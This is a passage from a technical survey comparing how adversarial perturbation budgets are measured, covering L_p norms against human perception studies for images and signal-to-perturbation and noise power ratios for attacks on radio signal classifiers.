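| Cat | central square, all colours | 30,603 | 12 |

The design tests every L_p norm with p > 0 at once. A pattern that moves s values by a steps each has norm a · s^(1/p). If people noticed a change exactly when some L_p norm passed a threshold for that picture, two patterns with the same s on the same picture would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. On the cat, however, 288 scattered red values became noticeable at 62 steps, and 288 red values around the eyes at 37. The difference is far too large for chance (p-value ≈ 0.00001), so no L_p norm with any threshold describes what these viewers saw. L_0 also fails, because it does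 not depend on the size of the change.

The medians also show that the usual bound of 8/255 gives false acceptances, because it allows changes that people notice. Half the participants had noticed the square on the panda by 6 steps. For FGSM noise on the same picture, the median L_1 norm was 1,068,581, or about 4 steps for each colour value. The bound also excludes some changes that many participants did not see, such as a change of 128 steps in a single red value, which is 16 times the bound.

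Perturbation power is no better at predicting whether people will notice a change. On the macaw image, the median L_2 norm at which people noticed the change was about 1,049 for PGD noise and 4,402 for the whole-picture pattern, a difference of 12.5 dB in power. The whole-picture pattern mostly lowers the contrast, which is probably harder to see than fine-grained noise.

These thresholds come from a demanding test, in which participants watched the change grow and could step back to the original. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector may never have seen the original. This does not affect the comparisons between patterns, because participants judged every pattern the same way.

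### How people grade attacked images

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, studied how noticeable or annoying adversarial changes are to people. They ran six attacks at five strengths on 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each altered image beside its original and graded the difference from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers then checked how well each norm, and each of 15 established measures of image quality, predicted the average grades. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the images in the same order as the viewers did.

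| Measure | Rank correlation with viewers' grades |
|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 |
| L_2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | 0.939 |
| L_0 | 0.915 |
| L_∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that L_p norms are unsuitable and that the quality measures are a solid alternative. The table supports this for L_∞, which did worse than everything else they tested, probably because some attacks change every pixel by the maximum while others change only a few pixels that much. But L_2 did well, and of the 15 quality measures only MAD ranked the images better. PSNR ties with L_2 because, for images of one size, it is the same measurement on a logarithmic scale. PSNR's higher linear correlation (0.962 against 0.914) therefore reflects the curve fitted to the grades, not extra information about vision.

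L_2 appears to be a reasonable guide to how visible noise is among similar kinds of noise but a poor one across different kinds, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with Sen and colleagues' finding that L_2 fails. The 360 images all contained noise from gradient-based attacks, with damage ranging from invisible to severe, and such a wide range is fairly easy to rank. Sen and colleagues compared very different patterns near the point where people first notice them. Of the measures they tested, the L_3 norm varied least across all their just-noticeable images, but it still varied considerably.

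### What viewers see at 8/255

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested whether people notice changes made within three common bounds. The attack adds noise to photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning a person's likeness. For each bound, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of original and altered photographs side by side and said which was altered, or that the two were the same. They answered wrongly 65% of the time at 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255.

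The paper treats the 65% error rate as chance performance, since random guessing among three answers gives 67% errors. However, every pair contained an altered photograph, so a viewer who saw no difference and answered "the same" was always wrong. The 65% error rate could therefore also mean that people spotted about a third of the changes. The result at 8/255 is clearer, because viewers picked out 61% of the altered photographs.

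People find far fewer perturbations when they have no original to compare. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks vision-language models, participants labelled 50 images, half of them perturbed, as clean or perturbed. They flagged 42% of the perturbed images at an ε of 16 steps and 27.4% at 8 steps. They were also less accurate on the clean images at 8 steps. Someone who flagged 27.4% of all images at random would flag the same share of the perturbed ones, so this figure doesn't show how well people detect perturbations unless we also know how often they flagged clean images.

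In a second test in the same study, four attacks with the same L_∞ bound, an ε of 16 steps, were not equally visible. Ten participants each saw ten images from each attack and chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because each participant had to choose half of the images, the average was fixed at 50%, and these percentages measure only relative visibility.

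Some recent authors describe 8/255 cautiously. The survey instructions in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) use 8/255 as the example of a "highly perturbed" image and 1/255 as the example of a minimal change.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared their 8/255 perturbations with ordinary edits using two measures of image similarity, LPIPS and SSIM. LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements. Lower values mean more similar images. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports the same two measures.

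| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG re-encode (Khanmohammadi and colleagues) | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 (Khanmohammadi and colleagues) | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize (Khanmohammadi and colleagues) | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Attack at 8/255 (*RAID*) | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Attack at 16/255 (*RAID*) | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Attack at 32/255 (*RAID*) | 0.40 | 0.47 |

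By LPIPS, the vision-language attack changed images on average about 11 times as much as the JPEG re-encode and slightly less than the crop. The highest LPIPS for a single image was 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues write that the perturbation is visible on close inspection in a minority of images, and they make "no claim of invisibility". *RAID* also avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows that measured distortion is low, not that people see nothing.

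The comparison with the crop is less conclusive than it seems. By SSIM, the crop is a much larger change than the perturbation, but by LPIPS the two are about equal. LPIPS also responds to slight misalignments that people miss, so the crop's score may overstate how visible it is. A perturbation with the same LPIPS score could therefore be easier to see than the crop.

### Perceptual measures as budgets

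If norms describe vision poorly, a budget can bound a perceptual measure instead. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a budget in 2020 that limits the LPIPS distance between x and x + δ. According to Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, that work gave evidence that this budget covers nearly all norm-bounded attacks and spatial deformations of the image. It would therefore reduce the false rejections that shifts and rotations cause.

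An attacker can fool the perceptual measure as well as the classifier. Ghildyal and Liu took 12,227 sets of images, each with a reference and two distorted versions. In every set, all the people asked had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. They then added a small perturbation to the closer version until the measure rated it as the more distant one. The perturbations are too small to notice, so the viewers' preference would stay the same. Every measure in their study was vulnerable to common attacks, including FGSM, PGD and an attack that changes one pixel.

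In these attacks, an unnoticed change produces a large measured distance, which would be a false rejection if the measure served as a budget. A false acceptance would be a visible change with a small measured distance. The experiment does not directly demonstrate this, but a measure that can so easily be made to overstate a change may well be made to understate one too, especially when an attacker searches for its errors.

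Sen and colleagues found a related problem with distances inside a network. They measured the L_2 distance between activations in the last hidden layer of Inception v3 for macaw pictures that people had found just noticeably different. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red pixels and 13.6 for PGD noise. Adversarial noise is designed to move a network's activations, so a distance based on activations can greatly overstate how large the change looks to people. SSIM values for just-noticeable changes were also inconsistent.

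Another option is to ask people during the attack. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used an evolutionary search that generated up to 20 candidate images at a time. A participant picked the candidates that looked closest to the original, and the search used them to produce the next set. About ten rounds were enough to find a misclassified image. Participants largely agreed with one another, and their choices could differ from a ranking by L_1 norm. This method lets the attacker use human judgement without a formula for it, but it takes too much of people's time for the millions of attacks that adversarial training needs.

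Human ratings are more practical for checking finished attacks. *SCOOTER* (2025) sets out a procedure for evaluating attacks that have no norm bound. Each participant rates 106 images, some real and some attacked, by how modified they look, and attention checks identify careless participants.

### A norm ball as a test set

Norms can still be useful for testing robustness, despite the evidence against them as a model of vision. A robustness test needs changes that should not alter the correct answer, so a visible perturbation is acceptable as long as the picture still shows the same thing. A tester who perturbs thousands of images cannot ask a person to label each result, and has to assume that x + δ keeps the label of x. Goodfellow therefore compares norms by how well they serve for "propagating labels" from one image to its neighbours.

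This purpose limits ε. If two images from different classes are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them is d/2 from each. With a budget of d/2 or more, a classifier would have to give that image both labels. For the 7 and the 9 above, the limit is 1.6 in L_2 and 0.498 in L_∞, so an L_∞ bound of 0.3 avoids this conflict for this pair.

False rejections also matter less here, because a test set can be useful even if it is incomplete. A classifier that fails inside the norm ball has made a real mistake, however it behaves outside it. But success inside the ball is not evidence that a classifier is secure in general.

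Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that much of the literature made this error. Goodfellow is one of the co-authors. They object to security claims for defences against small perturbations, and leave aside work that studies such perturbations for other reasons, such as generalisation. A security claim, in their view, needs at least one realistic attacker who faces the stated limit. They distinguish five such limits:

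- The change must be undetectable beside the original.
- The change may be visible but must preserve the content.
- The attacker may submit any input that does not look suspicious.
- The attacker may submit any input with a certain kind of content, such as any picture of a cat.
- The attacker may submit anything.

Only the undetectable change resembles what a norm bound is usually taken to mean, and practical attackers often have more freedom. In one of the paper's examples, a person illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers want to see the match and will tolerate obvious cropping or a larger background, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Borji makes a similar point about road signs and automated face checks, where there may be no one looking at the input.

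Borji would drop the bound and count any input as adversarial if its correct label is unchanged and the classifier gets it wrong. That definition includes rotations, blur and visible noise. It is less convenient than a norm ball, because someone has to establish the correct label whenever a change goes beyond the familiar kinds. But restricting changes to a norm ball has a measurable drawback. Salamati and colleagues ran their search on networks trained for robustness under L_∞ and still found misclassified images that looked the same as the originals.

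## Why radio research measures perturbations against signal or noise power

A radio signal has no human viewer, so radio researchers do not need to ask whether people would notice a perturbation. Energy suits their work better than other measures of size because transmitters have limited power and energy is the same in the time and frequency domains. They divide the perturbation's energy by that of the signal or the noise because received amplitude is arbitrary and engineers describe noise by power ratios.

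### Received amplitude

O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, start from a standard model of reception,

r(t) = c · s(t) + n(t),

where s is the transmitted signal, r the received signal, n thermal noise and c a constant for path loss or gain. The value of c depends on the distance between transmitter and receiver and on the equipment, neither of which identifies the modulation scheme. In free space, doubling the distance halves the amplitude, which lowers the SPR of a fixed perturbation by 6 dB.

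O'Shea and colleagues treat unknown scaling as something a classifier has to tolerate, much as an image classifier tolerates changes in lighting. Photographs, however, have a fixed scale from 0 to 255, so an absolute ε has a stable meaning. Radio receivers also convert signals to a limited number of levels, and Flowers and colleagues note that the converter's precision could restrict a perturbation to steps between those levels. But the received power that one step represents depends on the gain of the amplifier before the converter, so a step is not a stable unit.

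Relative amplitudes within a signal do matter. 16-QAM symbols have several amplitude levels and QPSK symbols have one, and multiplying a whole signal by a constant preserves that difference.

Spectrum sensing, the task of detecting whether anyone is transmitting on a frequency, is a harder test of this argument because received power can itself indicate a transmission. But even a conventional energy detector uses a ratio. It divides the average power of the received samples by the noise power and reports a transmission if the result exceeds a threshold. This works badly when the noise power is uncertain. *Deep Learning for Spectrum Sensing* (Gao, Yi and colleagues, 2019) puts the detector's practical limit at an SNR of about −6 dB, whereas the IEEE 802.22 standard requires detection at −15 dB.

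Gao and colleagues trained a neural network, DetectNet, on signals scaled to the same energy. They did this because energy made little difference in their simulations, scaling exposed the structure of the modulation better, and a model that ignores energy should still work if the background noise changes. With 128 samples of GFSK, a frequency-based modulation scheme, DetectNet detected 90% of transmissions at an SNR of −11.0 dB, with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. The calculated limit for an energy detector was −5.6 dB, even with unlimited noise samples for estimating the noise power. DetectNet's advantage was smaller for 16-QAM, at about 3 dB. In these simulations, discarding the absolute energy level did little harm, even though that level helps with detection.

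### Transmitter power

Flowers and colleagues point out that a transmitter has a fixed power budget, so any power it uses for a perturbation is unavailable for the signal. If the two are uncorrelated, their powers add. At an SPR of 10 dB, the signal gets 10/11 of the total, a loss of 0.4 dB. At 0 dB, it gets half, a loss of 3 dB. An L_2 bound directly limits the power diverted to the perturbation, which is why Sadeghi and Larsson call the L_2 norm a natural choice for wireless communication.

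However, a transmitter's power limit is an absolute number of watts, so it justifies capping the perturbation's energy but not dividing by the power of someone else's signal. The hardware also has limits other than average power. Flowers and colleagues mention that power amplifiers can respond nonlinearly and distort the perturbation. A perturbation with high peaks is more prone to this distortion than a flat one of equal energy, but an L_2 bound treats the two alike.

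### Noise and bit errors

Radio engineers judge a link by its bit error rate, the share of bits that the receiver decodes wrongly. For BPSK in Gaussian noise, the textbook formula for this rate depends only on E_s/N_0, the energy of a symbol divided by the noise power per unit of bandwidth. At 10 dB, about 4 bits in a million are wrong. Halving the signal power lowers the ratio to 7 dB, where about 8 bits in 10,000 are wrong. Amplifying the signal and the noise equally does not change the error rate.

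Flowers and colleagues argue that this gives radio researchers a direct measure of harm, whereas image researchers use ε as a stand-in for human perception. But the formula covers only random noise. An adversarial perturbation of the same power may cause more or fewer errors, so researchers have to measure the error rate under attack.

E_s/N_0 also differs from an SNR based on sample powers. With eight samples per symbol, a symbol's energy is eight times the average sample power, so E_s/N_0 is 9 dB higher than the sample-based SNR if the noise fills the whole sampled band. Flowers and colleagues calculate their perturbation-to-noise ratio by subtracting the SPR from E_s/N_0, so it exceeds a PNR based on sample powers by the same amount.

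### Energy in time and frequency

Radio engineers often work with a signal's frequency components instead of its time samples. The discrete Fourier transform converts n samples x_0, …, x_(n−1) into n components,

X_k = (1/√n) · Σ_j x_j e^(−2πijk/n).

Parseval's theorem states that, with the factor 1/√n, the energy is the same in both forms:

Σ_j |x_j|² = Σ_k |X_k|².

For two samples, the components are (x_0 + x_1)/√2 and (x_0 − x_1)/√2. The signal (3, 1) becomes (2.83, 1.41), and its energy is 9 + 1 = 10 before the transform and 8 + 2 = 10 after it. Norms other than L_2 can change. When the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.141, 0), its L_2 norm stays at 0.141, but its L_∞ norm rises from 0.1 to 0.141, its L_1 norm falls from 0.2 to 0.141, and its L_0 count falls from 2 to 1.

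Many software libraries omit the factor 1/√n, and this multiplies every energy by n. The signal (3, 1) then becomes (4, 2), and its energy rises from 10 to 20. The perturbation's energy also doubles, so the SPR does not change, but anyone using an absolute L_2 bound has to adjust it.

The exact equality fails for a spectrogram, which comes from applying the transform to short, often overlapping, weighted stretches of a signal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack*, perturb the magnitudes in such a representation and then convert the result back into a signal. They give an inequality in place of Parseval's equality:

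‖δ‖_2 ≤ √(3/N) · ‖β‖_2,

where β is the change in the magnitudes, δ the resulting change in the signal, and N the window length. In their experiments N is 2,048, which makes the factor 0.038. A limit on β therefore also limits the energy added to the signal.

Li and colleagues set their perturbation limit as a fraction α of the recording's size because a wideband recording contains many transmissions and no single SNR describes it. But they apply α to energies in their description of the method and to norms in the listed algorithm. With α = 3%, the minimum SPR in the time-frequency representation is 15.2 dB if α applies to energies and 30.5 dB if it applies to norms.

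Two perturbations with equal energy can have different effects at the receiver. Flowers and colleagues note that receivers filter out signals outside their band, so a perturbation at those frequencies may never reach the classifier. An attacker may also need to control the shape of the spectrum, which a bound on total energy does not restrict. Adesina and colleagues describe attacks that aim to preserve both the signal's bit error rate and its spectral shape.

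### Unit-energy normalisation

Unit-energy normalisation removes the arbitrary scale of received signals. It divides every sample of an input x by √E, where E = Σ|x_j|² is the input's energy. The signal (3, 1) has an energy of 10, and dividing by √10 ≈ 3.16 gives (0.949, 0.316), whose energy is 1. A signal with twice the amplitude, (6, 2), has an energy of 40, and dividing by √40 ≈ 6.32 gives the same result.

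In *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, O'Shea and West (2016) apply this to each 128-sample example in a widely used collection of simulated radio signals. They do so to remove simulation artefacts that would not reliably appear in a real experiment. Without this step, a classifier might learn that one simulated modulation scheme is slightly louder than another.

Distance still affects a received signal after normalisation. A signal from farther away arrives weaker, with the same receiver noise, and normalisation scales both by the same factor, so the SNR stays low.

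If every input has ‖x‖_2 = 1, a fixed L_2 radius sets the same minimum SPR for all of them. For any single input, ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ε is equivalent to SPR ≥ 10 log₁₀(‖x‖_2² / ε²), and the right-hand side simplifies to −20 log₁₀ ε when ‖x‖_2 = 1. A radius of 0.1 then gives a minimum SPR of 20 dB, and a radius of 0.316 gives a minimum of 10 dB.

If the energies vary, a fixed SPR requires a different radius for each input:

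ε(x) = ‖x‖_2 · 10^(−SPR/20).

For signals with energies of 1 and 4, an SPR of 20 dB requires radii of 0.1 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for both would give the stronger signal an SPR of 26 dB.

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, study a single perturbation that an attacker adds to every signal, so they need one radius for the whole dataset. They use

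ε = √(PNR / (SNR + 1)) · (average of ‖x‖_2 over the training set),

with both ratios as plain numbers, not decibels. This gives the intended ratio exactly for inputs of average norm. An input with half that norm would have an SPR 6 dB lower. If every input has the same energy, this problem disappears.

The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for noise in the recorded input. If the noise power is 1, the signal power equals the SNR and the recorded input has a power of SNR + 1. Measuring signal power on a noisy recording therefore overestimates it, by 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, 3 dB at 0 dB and 10.4 dB at −10 dB. The relation PNR = SNR − SPR holds only if both ratios on the right use the power of the signal without noise.

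### Three meanings of "unit"

Researchers use "unit" or "normalised" for at least three scales. O'Shea and West set the energy of each example to 1. Flowers and colleagues assume an energy of 1 per transmitted symbol when they derive their attack budget, but set the average power per sample to 1 at the classifier's input. The table compares these scales for an example of 128 complex samples, with eight samples per symbol and an SPR of 10 dB.

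| Quantity set to 1 | Energy of the example | Average power per sample | L_2 norm of δ | FGSM step ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per example | 1 | 0.0078 | 0.316 | 0.020 |
| Energy per symbol | 16 | 0.125 | 1.26 | 0.079 |
| Average power per sample | 128 | 1 | 3.58 | 0.224 |

The last column divides the L_2 norm by 16, because FGSM changes all 256 real values by the same amount. Flowers and colleagues report the value of 0.079 and compare it, with reservations, to the panda's 0.007. At the scale of their classifier's input, the same perturbation would have an ε of 0.224.

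Confusing average power with total energy can make an experiment meaningless. Hameed and colleagues used their L_2 bound of 3 with signals that had an average power of 1. The same bound would allow a perturbation with up to nine times the signal's energy if each example had a total energy of 1.

O'Shea and colleagues normalise the signal before it passes through the simulated channel, setting the average transmit power to 0 dB, which is a power of 1 relative to their reference. The channel then changes the scale, so this setting does not fix the energy of the received examples.

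### Rescaling after the attack

A receiver may normalise its input after the attacker has added the perturbation. Like any amplification, this changes the perturbation's norm but not the SPR, PNR or SNR. For example, if a signal has an energy of 1 and an orthogonal perturbation has an energy of 0.1, their sum has an energy of 1.1. Scaling the sum back to an energy of 1 reduces the perturbation's L_2 norm from 0.316 to 0.302.

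Rescaling also makes some perturbations useless. Adding (0.3, 0.1) to the signal (3, 1) makes the signal 10% larger, and normalisation removes the change. Adding (0.1, −0.3) has the same SPR of 20 dB but turns the vector by nearly 6 degrees, which normalisation cannot undo. If an attacker calculates the gradient through the normalisation step, the gradient has no component along the signal, because changing the overall scale does not affect the classifier. An attacker who ignores the step may waste part of the budget on that component. SPR includes the wasted energy, so the two attacks could have equal budgets and very different effects.

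### The origin of PSR and PNR

Sadeghi and Larsson introduced PSR and PNR in 2018 by analogy with images. Researchers in computer vision looked for perturbations that a human observer would not notice, so Sadeghi and Larsson looked for perturbations that a radio receiver would not detect. Noise is always present at a receiver, so its power is an obvious reference. They proposed treating a perturbation as nearly imperceptible if its power is no greater than the noise power, but this threshold needs separate testing.

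They also used PSR to compare adversarial perturbations with conventional jamming, in which an attacker transmits random noise. Giving both the same PSR shows how much of the damage comes from the perturbation's design and how much from its power. Both ratios are used to report results, while the attack algorithm itself uses an absolute L_2 limit.

SPR and PNR respond differently when the legitimate transmitter moves. Suppose the received signal has a power of 100, the noise 5 and the perturbation 10, all in the same units. The SNR is 13 dB and the SPR 10 dB, so the PNR is 13 − 10 = 3 dB. If the transmitter moves away and its received power falls to 10 while the attacker stays in place, the SNR falls to 3 dB and the SPR to 0 dB, but the PNR is still 3 dB. To keep the SPR at 10 dB, the attacker would have to reduce its power by 10 dB, although nothing about the attacker has changed. PNR therefore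 describes a separate attacker's strength at the receiver more naturally. SPR suits a perturbation added by the signal's own transmitter, because the signal and perturbation then travel through the same channel.

### Transmitted and received power

Sadeghi and Larsson define the perturbation as it arrives at the receiver and leave out the channel from the attacker. Kim and colleagues instead cap the energy that the adversary transmits at P_max. Their channel coefficient contains the path-loss factor (d_0/d)^γ, which is about 0.002 for their reference distance d_0 of 1, distance d of 10 and exponent γ of 2.7. If this factor multiplies the amplitude, as in their formula, it reduces the received power by 54 dB. If it multiplies the power, as is usual for path loss, the reduction is 27 dB. Random fading and obstacles also change the received power. A PNR calculated from P_max could therefore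 be tens of decibels higher than one calculated at the receiver.

Kim and colleagues say the cap is meant to make the attack hard to detect and to save energy. Transmitted power determines how much energy the attack uses, but a receiver's chance of detecting it depends on how much power arrives.

The waveform also affects how much power reaches the receiver. Suppose two samples have channel gains of 1 and 0.1, and an attacker with a transmit energy of 1 wants to change both equally at the receiver. One method that Kim and colleagues test divides each entry of the desired perturbation by its channel gain. The attacker sends (0.0995, 0.995), and the receiver gets (0.0995, 0.0995), with an energy of 0.02. Another method maximises received power by multiplying each entry by its gain, or by the gain's conjugate if the gains are complex. The attacker then sends (0.995, 0.0995), and the receiver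 gets (0.995, 0.00995), with an energy of 0.99. Both attacks transmit at P_max, but their received energies differ by a factor of 50, or 17 dB. The stronger attack barely changes the second sample. It preserves the phase of each entry but changes the direction of the vector as a whole, although Kim and colleagues write that the method leaves the perturbation's direction unaffected.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, fix a ratio at the transmitters. In the system they study, a base station sends known reference signals, called pilots, from which a phone estimates the channel. A neural network compresses the estimate, and the phone returns it to the base station. The attacker transmits during the pilots and corrupts the estimate before compression. The budget is

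attacker's total transmitted energy ≤ 10^(PSR/10) × total transmitted pilot energy,

with PSR in decibels. At −4 dB, the attacker may transmit 40% as much energy as the base station. Both totals cover all antennas and the cyclic prefix, a copy of the end of each symbol that the transmitter sends before it. The prefix adds 32 samples to 1,024, so it raises the energy by about 3% if the power is even over time. Parseval's theorem gives the energy of the 1,024 samples from their frequency components, and the prefix comes on top.

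Zhai and colleagues treat the power that reaches the phone as an outcome, since it depends on the channel and the waveform, so they deliberately do not rescale the attack to it. Their attacker has 32 antennas, and aiming them at the phone can raise the received power by up to about 15 dB without any extra transmitted energy. A comparison at fixed received power would not have shown this advantage. The effect of a given transmitted ratio still depends on where the devices are. In the simulations, the attacker's channel is on average as strong as the base station's. If it were 10 dB weaker, the same PSR of −4 dB would correspond to about −14 dB at the phone.

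Reporting received power alongside the transmitted budget can separate the effect of aiming an attack well from the effect of designing its waveform well. At a PSR of −4 dB, the neural-network attack and a simpler attack that sends random symbols towards the phone delivered energy within 0.10 dB of each other. But the error in the base station's reconstructed channel was 5.3 dB higher under the neural-network attack, a difference that received power alone cannot explain.

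## Radio attacks under a power-ratio budget and their results

An attacker must turn a limit in decibels into specific values to add to the samples. The gradient of the loss gives the perturbation's direction, and the power ratio determines its size. Radio researchers combine the gradient and the ratio in two main ways. At equal power, the resulting perturbations differ in shape and can differ in effect.

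### Two ways to scale a gradient

The first method keeps the gradient g as it is, scales it to unit L_2 length and multiplies by the allowed norm:

δ = ‖x‖_2 · 10^(−SPR/20) · g / ‖g‖_2.

The second method keeps only the signs and chooses ε to give the required power. With n real entries, counting I and Q values separately,

δ = ε · sign(g), where ε = ‖x‖_2 · 10^(−SPR/20) / √n.

Suppose a four-entry signal has an energy of 4 and the budget is an SPR of 20 dB. The perturbation can then have a norm of at most 0.2. If the gradient is (3, 1, 1, 1), scaling it to this norm gives (0.173, 0.058, 0.058, 0.058), and the sign method gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Both perturbations have an energy of 0.04. For small perturbations the loss rises by about g·δ, which is 0.69 for the scaled gradient and 0.60 for the sign method.

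As long as the loss is nearly linear, no other perturbation of the same power does better than the scaled gradient. In this example, the sign method would need 1.25 dB more power to match it. The extra power needed is zero if all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude, about 2 dB if they follow a normal distribution, and larger if a few entries dominate. One-step attacks reported at the same SPR in different papers can therefore differ noticeably in strength.

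### The formula for the sign method

Flowers and colleagues derived a value of ε that depends only on the SPR and the number of samples per symbol. They assume that the signal has an average energy of 1 per symbol. The sign of the gradient is +1 or −1 for both the I and the Q value of a sample, so each complex sample of the unscaled perturbation has a squared magnitude of 1 + 1 = 2. A symbol that lasts for sps samples then has a perturbation energy of 2 × sps, and multiplying the perturbation by ε changes this to 2 × sps × ε². The budget allows an energy of 10^(−SPR/10) per symbol. Setting the two equal gives

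ε = √( 10^(−SPR/10) / (2 × sps) ).

At an SPR of 10 dB and 8 samples per symbol, ε = √(0.1/16) ≈ 0.079.

An intermediate line of equation 8 in the published derivation mistakenly divides the signal's energy by the perturbation's energy, instead of the reverse. At 10 dB, that line would give an ε of 0.79 and a perturbation with ten times the signal's energy. The final line is correct if the symbol in its exponent means the SPR in decibels, though elsewhere the same symbol stands for the perturbation's energy. Flowers and colleagues report an ε of 0.079, which agrees with the final line.

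For signals on any other scale, the same reasoning gives

ε = RMS × 10^(−SPR/20) / √2,

where RMS refers to the complex samples. This gives the other two values in the previous section's table of scales: 0.224 for unit power per sample and 0.020 for unit energy per example. Using the wrong value changes the attack a great deal. An ε of 0.079 on samples with unit power gives an SPR of 19 dB, so the attack is 9 dB weaker than intended. On examples with unit energy it gives an SPR of −2 dB, and the perturbation is stronger than the signal.

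The formula fixes the ratio for a signal of average energy, so the ratio for an individual example can differ. If 16-QAM symbols have an average energy of 1, single symbols have energies of 0.2, 1 or 1.8. A short stretch with an unusually high average of 1.2 has an SPR of 10.8 dB instead of 10 dB.

### Perturbations at the noise level

Sadeghi and Larsson used the scaled gradient. Their data came from RML2016.10a, a collection of 220,000 simulated signals that O'Shea and West published, covering 11 modulation schemes at 20 SNR levels from −20 to 18 dB. They trained VT-CNN2, a convolutional network that others had designed for this dataset, on half the examples and kept the other half for testing.

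The bisection search repeatedly halves the interval between zero and the largest norm the budget allows. If the classifier first fails at a norm of 0.3 and the maximum is 1, the search tests 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and after ten tests the interval is shorter than 0.001. A test counts as a success if the classifier gives any wrong label, even if the attacker was aiming for a different one.

The search assumes that a classifier that fails at one length also fails at every greater length. This is not always true, so the search can miss a shorter perturbation that works. It also never recalculates the gradient, while PGD recalculates it at every step.

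Even so, at all three SNR levels that Sadeghi and Larsson plotted, the attack could cause complete misclassification with a perturbation whose power was similar to the noise power. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy significantly.

A perturbation as strong as the noise has 1.6% of the signal's power at an SNR of 18 dB, but as much power as the signal at 0 dB. Complete misclassification with a perturbation at the noise level is therefore more striking at a high SNR.

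In the experiment, the attacker also had the advantages of knowing the network's parameters and the exact input, aligning the perturbation with that input sample by sample, and not having to send the perturbation through a channel.

### One perturbation for every signal

Sadeghi and Larsson removed some of these advantages with a universal perturbation, a single vector that an attacker adds to any signal. They took a small random set of examples, calculated the gradient of the loss for each, and scaled each gradient to unit L_2 length. They stacked the gradients as the rows of a matrix and found its first principal direction, the direction that the gradients have most in common. They multiplied this unit vector by the allowed norm to get the perturbation. The algorithm as printed does not specify how to choose the sign of the principal direction, which is arbitrary, but adding a vector and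 subtracting it generally have opposite effects on the loss.

At an SPR of 10 dB, this perturbation cut the classifier's accuracy by half. It was much more damaging than jamming with Gaussian noise of the same power, and it fooled the classifier more often than an earlier method for universal perturbations. With 50 examples at an SNR of 10 dB, it took 0.3 seconds to calculate, while the earlier method took 20.5 to 30.5 seconds, depending on the budget.

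At an SNR of 10 dB, an SPR of 10 dB corresponds to a PNR of 0 dB. At that level, a perturbation designed for each input could fool the classifier completely. A perturbation designed without knowing the input is therefore much less effective at the same power.

A universal perturbation loses surprisingly little effectiveness when the attacker knows neither the network nor the timing. Sadeghi and Larsson designed one for a different, fully connected network and shifted it by a random number of samples before adding it to each signal. It was about as effective against VT-CNN2 as one designed with full knowledge of VT-CNN2.

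### Comparison with random noise

Flowers and colleagues trained a similar network on the same dataset and attacked it with FGSM, using the formula above. As a baseline, they added Gaussian noise at the same power ratio.

FGSM reduced the classifier's accuracy more than Gaussian noise did, even at an SPR of 30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power. At 10 dB, FGSM brought accuracy below random guessing, which is about 9% for 11 classes. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, to have the same effect. These attacks were applied directly to the classifier's input, with no channel noise added afterwards.

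Vulnerability varies widely between signals, which the averages don't show. In the individual examples that Flowers and colleagues examined, a 16-QAM signal became vulnerable once the SPR dropped below 30 dB, but a BPSK signal only once it dropped below 15 dB, which takes about 30 times as much perturbation power. Using one SPR for all classes therefore tests some modulation schemes much more severely than others.

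Random noise added after the attack can also undo it. With the perturbation at an SPR of 10 dB, the classifier recognised the BPSK signal in some trials when E_s/N_0 was 17 dB, and it was right on average at about 13 dB. Flowers and colleagues describe the noise at 13 dB as half as strong as the perturbation, but their ratio is based on E_s/N_0. If the noise fills the whole sampled band, its power per sample is about four times that of the perturbation. The 8PSK and 16-QAM examples showed no such recovery.

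### Training against a stated SPR

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, in *SafeAMC* (2022), trained modulation classifiers to resist attacks and recommended limiting the perturbation relative to the signal's energy. They state every attack's strength as an SPR, but the attack is PGD within an L_∞ ball, so they set the radius from the SPR. They do not give the conversion. If they used the sign-method formula, signals with an average power of 1 would have radii of 0.040, 0.071 and 0.126 at 25, 20 and 15 dB.

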